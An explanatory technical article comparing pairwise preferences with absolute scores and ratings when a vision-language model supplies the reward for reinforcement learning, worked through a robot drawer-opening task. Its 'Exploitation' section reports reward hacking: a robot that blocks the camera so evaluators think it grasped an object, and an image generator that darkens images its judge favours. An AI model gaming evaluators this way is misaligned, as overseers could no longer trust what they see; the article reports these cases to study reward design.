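# Pairwise comparisons versus absolute scores when a vision-language model supplies the reward

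## What does it mean to take a reward from a vision-language model?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the outcome, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. For most tasks, a person has to write the formula that computes the reward. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input, can replace this formula. A researcher gives the VLM a picture of the scene and a sentence stating the goal, then converts its answer into the reward.

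A VLM can compare two pictures and pick the one that better meets the goal, which yields a pairwise preference, or it can grade a single picture, which yields an absolute score (a number, a rating on a short scale, or a yes or no). Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) recommended pairs in *RL-VLM-F*, arguing that raw scores "can be noisy and inconsistent". Whether they were right affects how well the trained program does its task and how easily it learns to earn reward without doing it.

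### A robot arm and a drawer

The example throughout is a robot arm pulling open a drawer, one of the 50 simulated tasks in *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019). At every step the arm's controller receives a description of the scene, called the state. In Meta-World the state is a list of 39 numbers, including the gripper's position, how far the gripper is open, the position of the drawer handle and the position the handle should reach. The controller responds with an action of four numbers, three for movement in space and one for the force of the fingers. The policy is the function that turns states into actions. In practice it is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

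After each action the policy receives a reward, and the aim of training is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is a discount factor a little below 1. Yu and colleagues mostly use 0.99, with episodes of 500 steps. Suppose the drawer task gave a reward of 10 per step while the drawer is open and 0 before that. A policy that opens the drawer by step 100 and keeps it open would get a return of about 360, and one that takes until step 300 would get about 42. So the return depends on speed as well as success.

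The real reward for this task gives more credit for partial progress. Yu and colleagues wrote it as five times the sum of two terms, one that grows as the handle nears its target position and one that grows as the gripper nears the handle. Each term reaches 1 within a small tolerance and falls towards 0 with distance, so the reward never exceeds 10. The gripper term guides the arm to the handle, because an arm that moves at random will rarely open a drawer.

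### Why not just write the formula?

Writing such a formula takes work, and the result may still be poor. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward that took two hours to write and made a simulated robot do a backflip. The researchers thought the flip was less elegant than one they got from under an hour of human feedback. In another Meta-World task, the arm must sweep a cube into a hole, and the official reward includes a term for grasping the cube. The arm can push the cube in without grasping it, and Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect that this term held back the policies that depended on it.

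Small design choices in a reward can also have large effects. Meta-World has had two sets of hand-written rewards for the same tasks, and McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, trained the same algorithms on both. On a set of ten tasks, an algorithm called PaCo, which learns all ten at once, succeeded 26.2% of the time with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones. McLean and colleagues attribute the gap largely to scale. The older reward for picking up and placing an object reached about 1,200, while the newer rewards stay between 0 and 10 on every task. Mismatched scales cause problems when one network learns many tasks together, so the result applies only loosely to a policy that learns the drawer task alone.

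The harder obstacle is getting the information the formula needs. Both terms of the drawer reward are distances between points in space. A simulator stores those points as variables, but a camera supplies only pixels, so somebody has to add sensors or write tracking software for a real kitchen drawer. Even a list of coordinates is awkward for some objects. A reward for folding cloth has to track many points on the fabric, and the relevant points change from one fold to the next. Several groups have asked language models to write the reward code, which saves labour but usually still requires access to the simulator's code and state variables.

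A VLM needs an image and a sentence. For the drawer, Wang, Sun and colleagues used the sentence "to open the drawer". Their setup still relied on the simulator in other ways. The policy read the 39 numbers, and only the reward came from images. They made the robot transparent in those images so that the VLM would attend to the drawer, and they started the gripper close to the handle. Images without the robot can't provide an equivalent of the gripper term in the hand-written reward, so the starting position probably partly makes up for its absence.

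### From human choices to VLM choices

People supplied pairwise comparisons before vision-language models did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network, the reward model, to output rewards that would explain the person's choices, and then trained the policy on those rewards. The person judged under 1% of what the agent did. On a set of simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward.

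Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent with them than with absolute scores. They also ran a test without human judges, computing all the labels from the true reward. One reward model learned from comparisons between clips, and another learned to predict each clip's exact total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither method won consistently on Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards until little more than their sign remained. Since every label was correct, an unreliable judge cannot explain the advantage on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues think reward sizes varied so much that exact totals were hard to predict, and choices between clips were easier. Comparisons can therefore help for two separate reasons: the judge is more consistent, and the reward model has an easier prediction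 to learn. A result in their favour does not by itself show which reason applies.

Single-image rewards start with CLIP, a 2021 model whose image encoder and text encoder map into the same space. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together, so the cosine of the angle between an image's embedding and a sentence's embedding measures how well they match. A researcher can use that cosine directly as a reward. CLIP4MC adapted CLIP to Minecraft with YouTube videos. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) uses an unmodified CLIP to reward a single agent that learns thousands of goals stated in language. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated humanoid on the similarity between its image and prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned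 five of eight poses perfectly, managed hands on hips 64% of the time, and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms.

CLIP scores how well one image matches one sentence and cannot answer a question about two images. Later large VLMs, such as GPT-4V and Gemini, accept several images in one prompt and reply in text. This allowed Wang, Sun and colleagues to replace Christiano and colleagues' human judge with a VLM. Wang, Sun and colleagues had the VLM compare single images, whereas Christiano and colleagues used clips and found that they would need many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames.

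### Format and delivery

Two choices define any of these systems: the format, which is whether the VLM judges a pair of images or a single one, and the delivery, which is how its answer reaches the policy. In live querying, the VLM's output is the reward. In distillation, the VLM's stored answers train a smaller reward model, which supplies the reward. The two choices are independent, and published work covers all four combinations.

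Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP similarity to score each image on its own during training. They ran the images through CLIP in batches and gave the policy the similarity as its reward, with no reward model in between.

For their "VLM Score" baseline, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked the VLM to score each image on its own, from 0 to 1, for how well it met the goal. They then trained a reward model to reproduce those scores.

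RL-VLM-F uses paired comparisons and distills them into a reward model. The VLM picks the better of two images from the policy's own attempts, and the reward model learns from these choices.

The clearest example of the paired and live case comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator that draws eight images for the same prompt. A judge model, running on a server during training, compares the images two at a time. The reward for each image is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an image that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

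| | Live querying | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| **Single image** | CLIP similarity | The VLM Score baseline |
| **Pair of images** | Win rates in image generation | RL-VLM-F |

The usual reason to distil is to reduce the number of queries. A live reward needs an answer at every training step, and drawer training takes a great many steps. CLIP is small enough to answer at each one. With large VLMs, Wang, Sun and colleagues sent 40 queries for every 4,000 steps of drawer training and used the reward model for the rest. For cloth folding, where they used GPT-4V, a usage quota limited them to 500 queries in total. Distillation also changes the reward, because a model fitted to thousands of answers can average out some of the VLM's random mistakes but will make new mistakes on images unlike those it learned from.

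Unlike live scoring, live comparison requires an opponent for each image, because an image can't have a win rate without one. An image generator can supply opponents by drawing eight images from the same prompt. A robot halfway through opening a drawer has only its current camera image, so the designer must choose what to compare it with.

The table is useful mainly for interpreting experiments. When RL-VLM-F beats CLIP similarity, the format, the delivery and the underlying model all differ, so the result cannot be credited to any one of them. The comparison between RL-VLM-F and VLM Score is much cleaner, since both methods distil, use the same VLM, send it the same number of queries and train the same reward network apart from the loss function. Wang, Li and colleagues use live delivery on both sides of their comparison, but their pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model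 from any of the scorers they compare it with.

### The claim about scores

Wang, Sun and colleagues cite two earlier studies to support their statement that raw scores are noisy and inconsistent. One is by Rocamonde and colleagues, and the other introduced RoboCLIP, which rewards a robot according to how closely a video of its behaviour matches a demonstration or a text description. Both studied similarity scores, and neither asked a model to look at an image and write down a number. Rocamonde and colleagues also seem to offer the statement little support, since they blame their failures on known weaknesses of CLIP, such as poor spatial reasoning, and call its rewards "remarkably robust" provided the model is large enough.

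That leaves the VLM Score baseline as the paper's real evidence on prompted numbers. It did worse than RL-VLM-F on all seven tasks, but a bad policy is only indirect evidence of noisy scores, and noise seems to be the wrong diagnosis for the drawer task. There, the reward model trained on scores gave a reward of zero throughout a successful drawer opening. Wang, Sun and colleagues think this probably happened because the VLM had scored most of the training images 0. Such scores are quite consistent, but they carry almost no information about which image shows the drawer further open.

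### Exploitation

A policy exploits its reward, or "reward hacks", when it raises the reward it receives without doing the task better, or while doing it worse. In an early example from OpenAI, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the human evaluators as if it were grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

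The human judge in that example was choosing between pairs of clips, but the pairwise format did not help because the camera angle hid the same fact in both. A VLM looking at the same images would face the same problem. The robot in the drawer experiments is transparent, so its arm cannot block the view and this trick cannot work there, but a real arm could.

Distillation can also introduce errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training and then kept the reward model fixed, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley over and over. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play and captured only part of the true reward. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this, and RL-VLM-F likewise queries the VLM on new images as the policy changes.

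Querying the vision-language model live avoids the problem of a stale reward model, but the policy can exploit the model's errors. Wang, Li and colleagues trained an image generator directly on scores from a model called UnifiedReward. The scores rose steadily, but the images became unnaturally dark, which UnifiedReward tended to favour.

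## How do pairwise choices become a reward?

RL-VLM-F starts its policy and reward model from random weights and trains them in rounds. On the drawer task, each round has 4,000 steps followed by 40 comparisons, with a limit of 20,000 comparisons in total.

### One round of RL-VLM-F

At each step, the policy acts on the current state. The program saves the state, action, next state and reward in a replay buffer, and an image of the scene in an image buffer. Meanwhile, the policy trains on random batches from the replay buffer using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from old experience as well as new.

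The program then draws pairs of images at random from the buffer. The two images can come from different attempts, so an image of a shut drawer from the start of training may be paired with one of a half-open drawer from the latest attempt.

The VLM labels each pair in two stages. It first receives both images and the goal, and describes in free text what each image shows and whether they differ "in terms of achieving the goal". It then receives that description without the images and must choose which image better achieves the goal, answering 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 if the description was uncertain or reported no difference. A language model without vision could handle the second stage, but Wang, Sun and colleagues used the same VLM for both. They also tried asking for the label straight away, and the resulting policies did worse on three of four tasks.

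Only the goal sentence changes from task to task. The drawer goal describes a finished state, while the sweeping goal is "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". Phrasing the goal as a distance gives the VLM an explicit basis for ranking two failures, which helps early in training, when almost every image shows a failure.

The program drops the pairs that the VLM labelled −1 and adds the rest to those from earlier rounds. The reward model then trains on all of them. For the drawer, the reward model is an ensemble of three small image networks. Each network's output passes through a tanh function, which maps it to between −1 and 1.

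Finally, the program recalculates every reward in the replay buffer with the updated reward model. Otherwise SAC would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards, and the same outcome could have different rewards depending on when it happened. RL-VLM-F takes this step from PEBBLE, a 2021 method for learning from people's preferences. Christiano and colleagues had instead chosen training algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. After the recalculation, the policy attempts the task again and the next round begins.

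### The Bradley-Terry model

A choice between two images is not yet a number that a policy can maximise. The link is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives image A the reward r(A) and image B the reward r(B). The formula turns these into the probability that the labeller prefers B:

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

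Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(B)) gives an equivalent form:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. They compared clips, so they summed the rewards of each clip's frames before applying the formula. RL-VLM-F compares single images, so each sum has one term.

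Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities match the labels. The loss is the average, over all stored pairs, of

−log P(chosen image over rejected image)

This is small when the reward model gave the chosen image a high probability and large when it did not.

Suppose a reward model with no limit on its output gives 0.2 to an image of a shut drawer and 1.2 to an image of a slightly open one. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that the VLM prefers the open drawer 73% of the time. The loss for this pair is 0.31 if the VLM does prefer the open drawer and 1.31 if it picks the shut one. The force on the rewards is one minus the predicted probability of the VLM's choice, so choosing the open drawer pushes them apart with a force of 0.27, and choosing the shut one pushes them together with 0.73.

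Adding 5 to both rewards gives 5.2 and 6.2. The gap is still 1, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss is unchanged, whichever label the pair has. More comparisons therefore can't determine which of these two versions is right.

The loss can also use ties. When a person called two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between them, which pulls the two rewards together. They discarded a pair only when the person could not compare the clips at all. They argue that ties carry a good deal of information, provided there are not too many. RL-VLM-F uses −1 for both unsure replies and real ties, and discards both.

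### What the size of a gap measures

For a group of similar pairs, the upward and downward pushes on the reward gap balance when the predicted probability that the better image wins equals the share of labels that favour it. If that share is p, the gap settles at ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Share of labels favouring the better image | Gap in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
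| 99% | 4.6 |

With random draws from a large buffer, the VLM will almost never see the same pair twice. The share is therefore taken over pairs that look alike to the reward model, which pools their labels.

So the gap measures how reliably the labeller tells two images apart, which may not match how much progress toward the goal separates them. For example, a VLM might distinguish a shut drawer from a slightly open one 99% of the time, a slightly open one from a half-open one 95% of the time, and a half-open one from a fully open one 73% of the time. Starting from 0, the four images would get rewards of 0, 4.6, 7.5 and 8.5. Opening the drawer slightly would cover more than half of the total range, while going from half open to fully open would add only 1. The order is correct, so a perfect policy would still open the drawer fully, but a policy that is still learning would have much less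 incentive to finish than to start.

A labeller that is always right causes another problem, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and something outside the labels has to limit it. RL-VLM-F uses tanh to keep rewards between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 2, which corresponds to 88%. Labels that are right 95% of the time and labels that are right 99% of the time both lead to gaps near that limit, so the learned gaps are about the same for both. The rewards for every stage from shut to open must also fit within that range of 2. The rewards in the example above could not occur in RL-VLM-F, where the last stages would have to share whatever range the first one left.

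The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that labellers are very reliable on distant pairs, because gaps add up. If a labeller is right 95% of the time on A against B, and again on B against C, the model predicts 99.7% for A against C. But Christiano and colleagues noted that human raters make some mistakes however large the difference is, and they changed the formula to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The size of a learned reward depends partly on this assumption about errors. A labeller who is right 90% of the time implies a gap of 2.2 under the plain formula and 2.8 under theirs.

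### What comparisons can and cannot fix

These limits would remain even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied which reward functions would still be possible after unlimited labels of a given kind. For preferences, they assumed that the labeller exactly follows the Bradley-Terry formula with one added constant, β, which multiplies the rewards and sets how noisy the choices are.

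Their result for this labeller looks at first as if it contradicts the example of adding 5. If the labeller compares pieces of behaviour of every possible length, its choices determine the reward of every transition that can occur, including the zero point. The proof relies on an unusual comparison. One piece contains a single step, and the other contains no steps at all, so its total reward is 0 by definition. The probability that the labeller prefers the single step then gives its reward directly:

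r = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P))

This choice never arises when a VLM compares two images, because each side always contains exactly one image. The constant added to both sides cancels, as it did with 5.2 and 6.2. If any one image is taken as a reference, the labels determine the gap between its reward and every other image's, but not the reference image's reward itself.

Even this requires comparisons that connect all the images, directly or through a chain. If the VLM never compared images from one group with images from another, each group would have its own free constant. RL-VLM-F makes separate groups unlikely by drawing its pairs at random from everything the policy has done.

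The zero point therefore has to come from something other than the labels. Christiano and colleagues shifted and scaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread, partly because of this ambiguity. In RL-VLM-F, tanh limits where the zero point can be, and the starting weights and the course of training determine where it ends up. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best when every episode lasts 500 steps, because every policy's return shifts by the same amount, but it can when episodes can end early.

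The gaps have their own weakness because they come entirely from the labeller's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues also considered a labeller that never makes mistakes. Its choices between single images reveal only their order, so any rewards with the same order fit equally well. A noisy labeller is more informative because the frequency of its mistakes shows how close two options are.

Knowing only the order of the rewards may not be enough to find the best policy. Suppose the true rewards for a shut, a half-open and a fully open drawer are 0, 1 and 1.5. A gentle pull always leaves the drawer half open, so it earns 1. A hard pull opens it fully half the time and otherwise slips off the handle, leaving it shut, so it earns 0.75 on average and the gentle pull is better. If the reward for a fully open drawer were 10, the hard pull would earn 5 on average and would be better. Both sets of rewards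 put the three images in the same order, so a labeller who made no errors would give identical labels for both.

Skalse and colleagues caution that recovering reward gaps relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data. It also requires a value for β. Bradley-Terry training in effect sets β to 1, so the reward's scale depends on the VLM. If two VLMs have the same view of the goal, the more consistent one produces larger gaps. A VLM's mistakes also need not follow the formula. If it consistently favours the first image in the prompt or misses a small object, the share of correct labels reflects that bias as well as how close the images are.

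### Preferences that go round in a circle

Some sets of choices fit no reward. Suppose a VLM judges three pictures of a robot folding a cloth. It prefers A to B because the corner in A is nearer its target, B to C because B has fewer wrinkles, and C to A because the edges in C line up better. Each choice is reasonable on its own. But a state reward gives each image one number, so it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), and no three numbers satisfy all of these.

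The Bradley-Terry model can still fit rewards to a cycle of three choices. The three reward gaps around the cycle must sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. If these are the only labels, the best fit gives all three images the same reward, which reflects none of the three confident judgments. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is 0.69 per label, the same as if the labels were coin tosses. In a larger set of labels, the loss of information is usually partial because other comparisons still separate these images from the rest.

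A transition reward, which values the change from one image to the next, could fit the circular preferences by rewarding each of the three moves, but a policy could then collect reward forever by repeatedly moving the cloth from C to B to A and back to C.

### Training the policy without a reward model

A reward model's mistakes pass into everything trained on it. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLARE, a method that trains the policy directly on the VLM's stored preferences. PLARE therefore neither queries the VLM live nor distills its answers into a reward model.

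PLARE works from a fixed dataset, which for the simulated tasks contained 2,500 recorded episodes, about half of them successful. It draws 10,000 pairs of short segments and shows the VLM the first, middle and last frames of each segment. One frame would show little of what the robot is doing, and thirty would make each query slow. The VLM answers in the same two stages as in RL-VLM-F, with questions adapted to sequences, and the 10,000 comparisons take about ten hours. The policy then trains on the labels without collecting new experience, so the VLM never evaluates that policy's behaviour.

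The training objective comes from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the sum of rewards with a score based on the policy's own probabilities. For a segment σ made of states s and actions a,

score(σ) = sum over t of γᵗ × α × log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, γ is the discount factor and α is a constant. A segment scores highly if the policy would probably have taken the same actions. Training raises the scores of segments the VLM preferred relative to those it rejected, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the preferred actions.

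To justify replacing a reward with a log-probability, Hejna and colleagues start by assuming that preferences follow the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than acting as the best policy would. Suppose the true reward is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, and one clip shows the gripper moving towards the handle while another shows it moving away. Both clips have a total reward of 0, so a formula based on reward predicts an even split, yet anybody would prefer the first. The advantage favours the first clip because the second contains worse actions.

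The next step uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a version of the problem in which the policy also earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In that setting the best policy π* and its advantage A* satisfy

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α)

Taking logarithms gives A* = α log π*. An action's advantage is the policy's log-probability for it times the constant α, so no second network is needed to learn the advantage.

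This also removes the arbitrary constant, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1 in every state. If two actions have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, adding the same constant to both log-probabilities could double the probabilities to 1.4 and 0.6, which sum to 2. A reward model has no such constraint, so its zero point can drift.

The argument also helps explain RL-VLM-F. A VLM that compares two images of an unfinished task is judging progress, much like the person watching the two clips, and RL-VLM-F uses that judgment as the reward at every step. Its reward model arguably learns something closer to an estimate of how near the goal is than to a reward in the usual sense.

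Hejna and colleagues prove that their objective recovers the best policy, given unlimited preferences from a labeller that follows their formula. With limited data, many policies can reach the same minimum loss, including some that favour actions absent from the recordings, whose outcomes are unknown. The version that Luu and colleagues use multiplies the rejected segment's score by a further constant, λ. If λ is 1, the policy can lower its probability for both segments equally without changing the loss. With λ below 1, doing so raises the loss, which keeps the policy closer to the recorded actions.

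Between 20% and 30% of PLARE's labels were wrong. Luu and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to limit the effect of these errors. The best dropout rate varied from task to task.

Luu and colleagues tested the effect of removing labels that called two segments equal. These made up 3% of the labels on the drawer task and 36% on a task where the robot slides a plate. Removing them raised the average success rate by one to five points on all four tasks, though most of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. This mildly supports RL-VLM-F's practice of discarding such pairs. Christiano and colleagues claim that ties are informative, but they were referring to ties computed from the true reward, where both clips had earned the same amount. A VLM may label two segments equal because it failed to detect a difference.

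Dropping the reward model also reduces the number of parameters and the training time. On the drawer task, PLARE used 0.28 million parameters and took 0.4 hours for 500,000 training steps, against 1.42 million parameters and 1.3 hours for RL-VLM-F. When both methods used the same VLM labels, PLARE's policies did about as well as RL-VLM-F's or better. However, PLARE still gives each segment a single score, so no policy can satisfy circular preferences between segments.

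### Ranking more than two images

A VLM that accepts two images in a prompt can usually accept five, and one request can then return a full ranking. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best image from the whole group, then the best of those left, and so on. For K images ranked from first to last,

P(ranking) = product over k from 1 to K of exp(r(k)) / (exp(r(k)) + exp(r(k+1)) + … + exp(r(K)))

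where r(k) is the reward of the image in place k. The denominator at each stage includes only the images still available.

With two images, the product has two factors. The first is exp(r(1)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The second is exp(r(2)) / exp(r(2)) = 1, because only one image remains, so the two models are identical for pairs.

With three images whose rewards are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the probability of picking the first image from all three is 67%, and the probability of then picking the second over the third is 73%. Multiplying them gives 49% for the full ranking. Adding 5 to all three rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because exp(5) cancels in every factor, so rankings, like pairs, don't determine the zero point of the reward.

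The alternative is to break a ranking into the pairs it implies and train on those with the Bradley-Terry loss. A ranking of three images gives three pairs, four images give six, and five give ten. This loss treats the pairs as independent even though they are not. Three independent comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are circles. With the rewards above, Bradley-Terry gives those two outcomes a combined probability of 13%, although a ranking can never contain a circle. Plackett-Luce gives probability only to the six possible rankings. Separate rankings can still contradict each other, so circles can appear when the program combines the answers to many queries.

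In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) applied Plackett-Luce to a VLM's rankings, which they believe nobody had done before. They kept most of the RL-VLM-F loop but shortened each round to 500 steps, and had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rank groups of three, four or five images from the buffer. Their program discarded any reply that wasn't a valid ranking.

Ranking groups of images takes fewer prompts than comparing pairs. RL-VLM-F sends two prompts for each pair, so four pairs per round came to 1,456 prompts over a whole run. Four groups per round needed 728 prompts, and each prompt ranked four images, which orders six pairs. However, the VLM has to process more images at once, and a complete ranking has no equivalent of −1, so the VLM must order two nearly identical images even when it detects no difference between them.

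Katkuri and colleagues also broke the same rankings into pairs and trained reward models on the pairs. The resulting policies succeeded about as often as those trained with Plackett-Luce, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

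## How does a judgment of a single image become a reward?

A score for one image is already a number, so it can serve as a reward without a formula like Bradley-Terry. But to be useful, it has to rise as the drawer opens. The policy learns little from a score that is zero for every image or that fluctuates while the drawer stays still.

### Similarity between an image and a sentence

The CLIP reward is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, the image's embedding u and the sentence's embedding v:

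r = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so the reward depends only on their directions and stays between −1 and 1. The sentence should read like a caption, because CLIP learned from captions. Wang, Sun and colleagues gave CLIP the sentence "The drawer is opened" but gave the VLM they prompted "to open the drawer".

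CLIP's training never ties a particular cosine to a finished task, even though the cosine looks like an absolute score. The same value could belong to an open drawer under one wording and a shut drawer under another. The cosine can still guide a policy if it rises with progress, but Wang, Sun and colleagues found it noisy over the course of successful attempts at their Meta-World tasks. Images of a shut drawer and a half-open one probably have very similar embeddings because they show the same cabinet, table and background. Policies trained on similarity from CLIP or the later model BLIP-2 solved only the easiest of the seven tasks, balancing a pole on a cart.

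The text version of RoboCLIP gives a whole attempt one score, using a video model trained on clips of human activities. In experiments by Wang, Sun and colleagues, it did poorly on all three Meta-World tasks. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, later reran CLIP and RoboCLIP and got better results, although success rates still went up and down throughout training.

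### A number from 0 to 1

A prompted VLM can be told what the numbers mean. The VLM Score baseline used two prompts, as RL-VLM-F did. The first defined a score of 1 as the goal achieved, and the second extracted the number from the VLM's reply, with −1 for unsure. The reward model r̂ then learned to minimise the average squared error:

loss = average of (r̂(image) − score)²

If the VLM scores three nearly identical images 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a reward model trained by regression minimizes its squared error by giving all three 0.4, so random mistakes average out. Unlike comparisons, regression also determines the reward's zero point, because adding 5 to every output would greatly increase the squared error.

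The baseline may have been at a slight disadvantage because Wang, Sun and colleagues used the same goal sentences for scores as for comparisons. The sweeping goal is phrased as a distance, which helps a VLM rank two failures but gives it no clear point of success when it sees only one image. The drawer goal doesn't have this problem, yet the baseline failed most plainly on the drawer task.

### Why the reward collapses to zero

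Nearly every image from early in training shows a failure and so scores 0. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect that these scores taught their reward model to output 0 for every image in the drawer task.

Squared error makes it easy for a reward model to make the mistake of giving every image the same score. Take 100 images, of which 95 show a shut drawer that the VLM scores 0 and five show a slightly open one that it scores 0.5. A reward model that always outputs 0 has an average loss of 0.0125, so learning to tell the two kinds apart can reduce the loss by at most that much. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best constant output would have a loss of 0.083, and telling images apart could reduce the loss by almost seven times as much. In a round where every score is 0, a constant output of 0 has zero loss, so the squared error doesn't push the reward model to change.

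The problem probably also sustains itself, because if every action earns 0, training doesn't favor pulling the handle over waving the gripper, and the next round of images looks much like the last one.

Comparisons avoid most of this. A reward model that gives every image the same reward has a loss of 0.69 per label, the same as a coin toss, however rare success is. It can reduce that loss only by giving different images different rewards. Pairs of shut drawers should drop out of training, because the VLM should answer −1 for them. With the same 100 images, about one random pair in ten contains one shut and one slightly open drawer. A round of 40 comparisons would therefore yield about four useful labels, and if the VLM answers correctly, the reward model trains only on those. A round of 40 scores would contain about two for slightly open drawers and 38 zeros, and the reward model would train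 on all 40.

So failed attempts still make the pairwise method discard most of its queries. They can also lead the VLM to invent differences. Luu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models claimed that one of two equally bad attempts was better. They give both the discarded pairs and the invented preferences as reasons to ask for ratings instead.

### Ratings on a short scale

Luu and colleagues, who also developed PLARE, call their rating method ERL-VLM. Its training loop closely follows that of RL-VLM-F. On the Meta-World tasks, it draws 50 random images from the policy's attempts every 5,000 steps and has Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each one, up to a total of 10,000 ratings.

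Rating an image takes two prompts. The first shows the VLM the image and the task, and asks it to focus on the target object and analyse the image "in term of completing the task". The second gives the VLM that analysis and a list of categories, such as Bad, Average and Good, and asks for a rating. For one image of a slightly open drawer, Gemini wrote that the task was partially completed and rated it Average. The goal sentences describe finished states. For example, the sweeping goal became "place the green cube so that it lies on the square hole", which a VLM can check in one image.

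Longer tasks need more than one image. Luu and colleagues also used ALFRED, a simulated household in which a robot follows written instructions by choosing actions such as moving ahead or picking something up. In ALFRED, the first prompt contains a sequence of images and the actions between them, and the VLM describes what changed at each step. The VLM then rates every step in response to a second prompt. In that prompt, Good means the task is complete, Bad means it is incomplete, and Average is only for partial completion or a step that seems critical, such as the target object coming into view. When a robot that was supposed to pick up a tomato took a knife instead, Gemini rated every step Bad.

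#### From a rating to a reward

The reward model has to output a number, but the labels are words. ERL-VLM connects the two with a formula from an earlier method for learning from human ratings. The program adds up the predicted rewards in each segment, which on the Meta-World tasks is a single image. It then rescales the totals within each training batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled value x. The range from 0 to 1 has one interval for each of the n ratings, with boundaries b₀ = 0 ≤ b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ = 1. The probability that the segment gets rating i is

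P(i) = exp(−(x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁)) / (sum over all ratings j of exp(−(x − bⱼ)(x − bⱼ₊₁)))

If x lies between the boundaries of rating i, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. Outside the interval the exponent is negative, and it falls further as x moves away. The likeliest rating is therefore always the one whose interval contains x. With three ratings and equal intervals, the probabilities are:

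| Rescaled reward x | Bad | Average | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 1 | 22% | 35% | 43% |

These predictions are cautious, since even the best image in the batch has only a 43% chance of a Good rating. Multiplying the exponent by a constant above 1 would sharpen them, much as β does in the Bradley-Terry model.

The program sets the boundaries from the data, so that each interval contains as many images as the VLM gave the corresponding rating. If a batch of 100 has 80 Bad, 15 Average and 5 Good ratings, the first boundary falls roughly between the 80th and 81st lowest rewards and the second between the 95th and 96th.

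The VLM judges each image by itself, but the rescaling makes each reward relative to the others in the batch. Adding 5 to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change x or the loss. Like comparisons, the ratings in ERL-VLM therefore can't determine the reward's zero point. They mainly teach the reward model to sort images into ordered groups.

#### Balancing the batches

The original rating method draws training batches at random and uses the cross-entropy loss, −log P(the VLM's rating). Luu and colleagues found that this often failed on the drawer task even when the ratings were reasonable. Early in training, most ratings are Bad, so many batches contain nothing else. Such a batch gives no information about where the boundaries belong or which image is better, and the reward model drifts towards predicting Bad for everything. The same problem flattened the VLM Score reward, which uses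 numbers instead of words.

They correct for this with stratified sampling and by weighting each image's loss according to how common its rating is. Stratified sampling requires each batch to include images from every rating class, so the handful of Average images appears repeatedly in training despite the hundreds of Bad ones.

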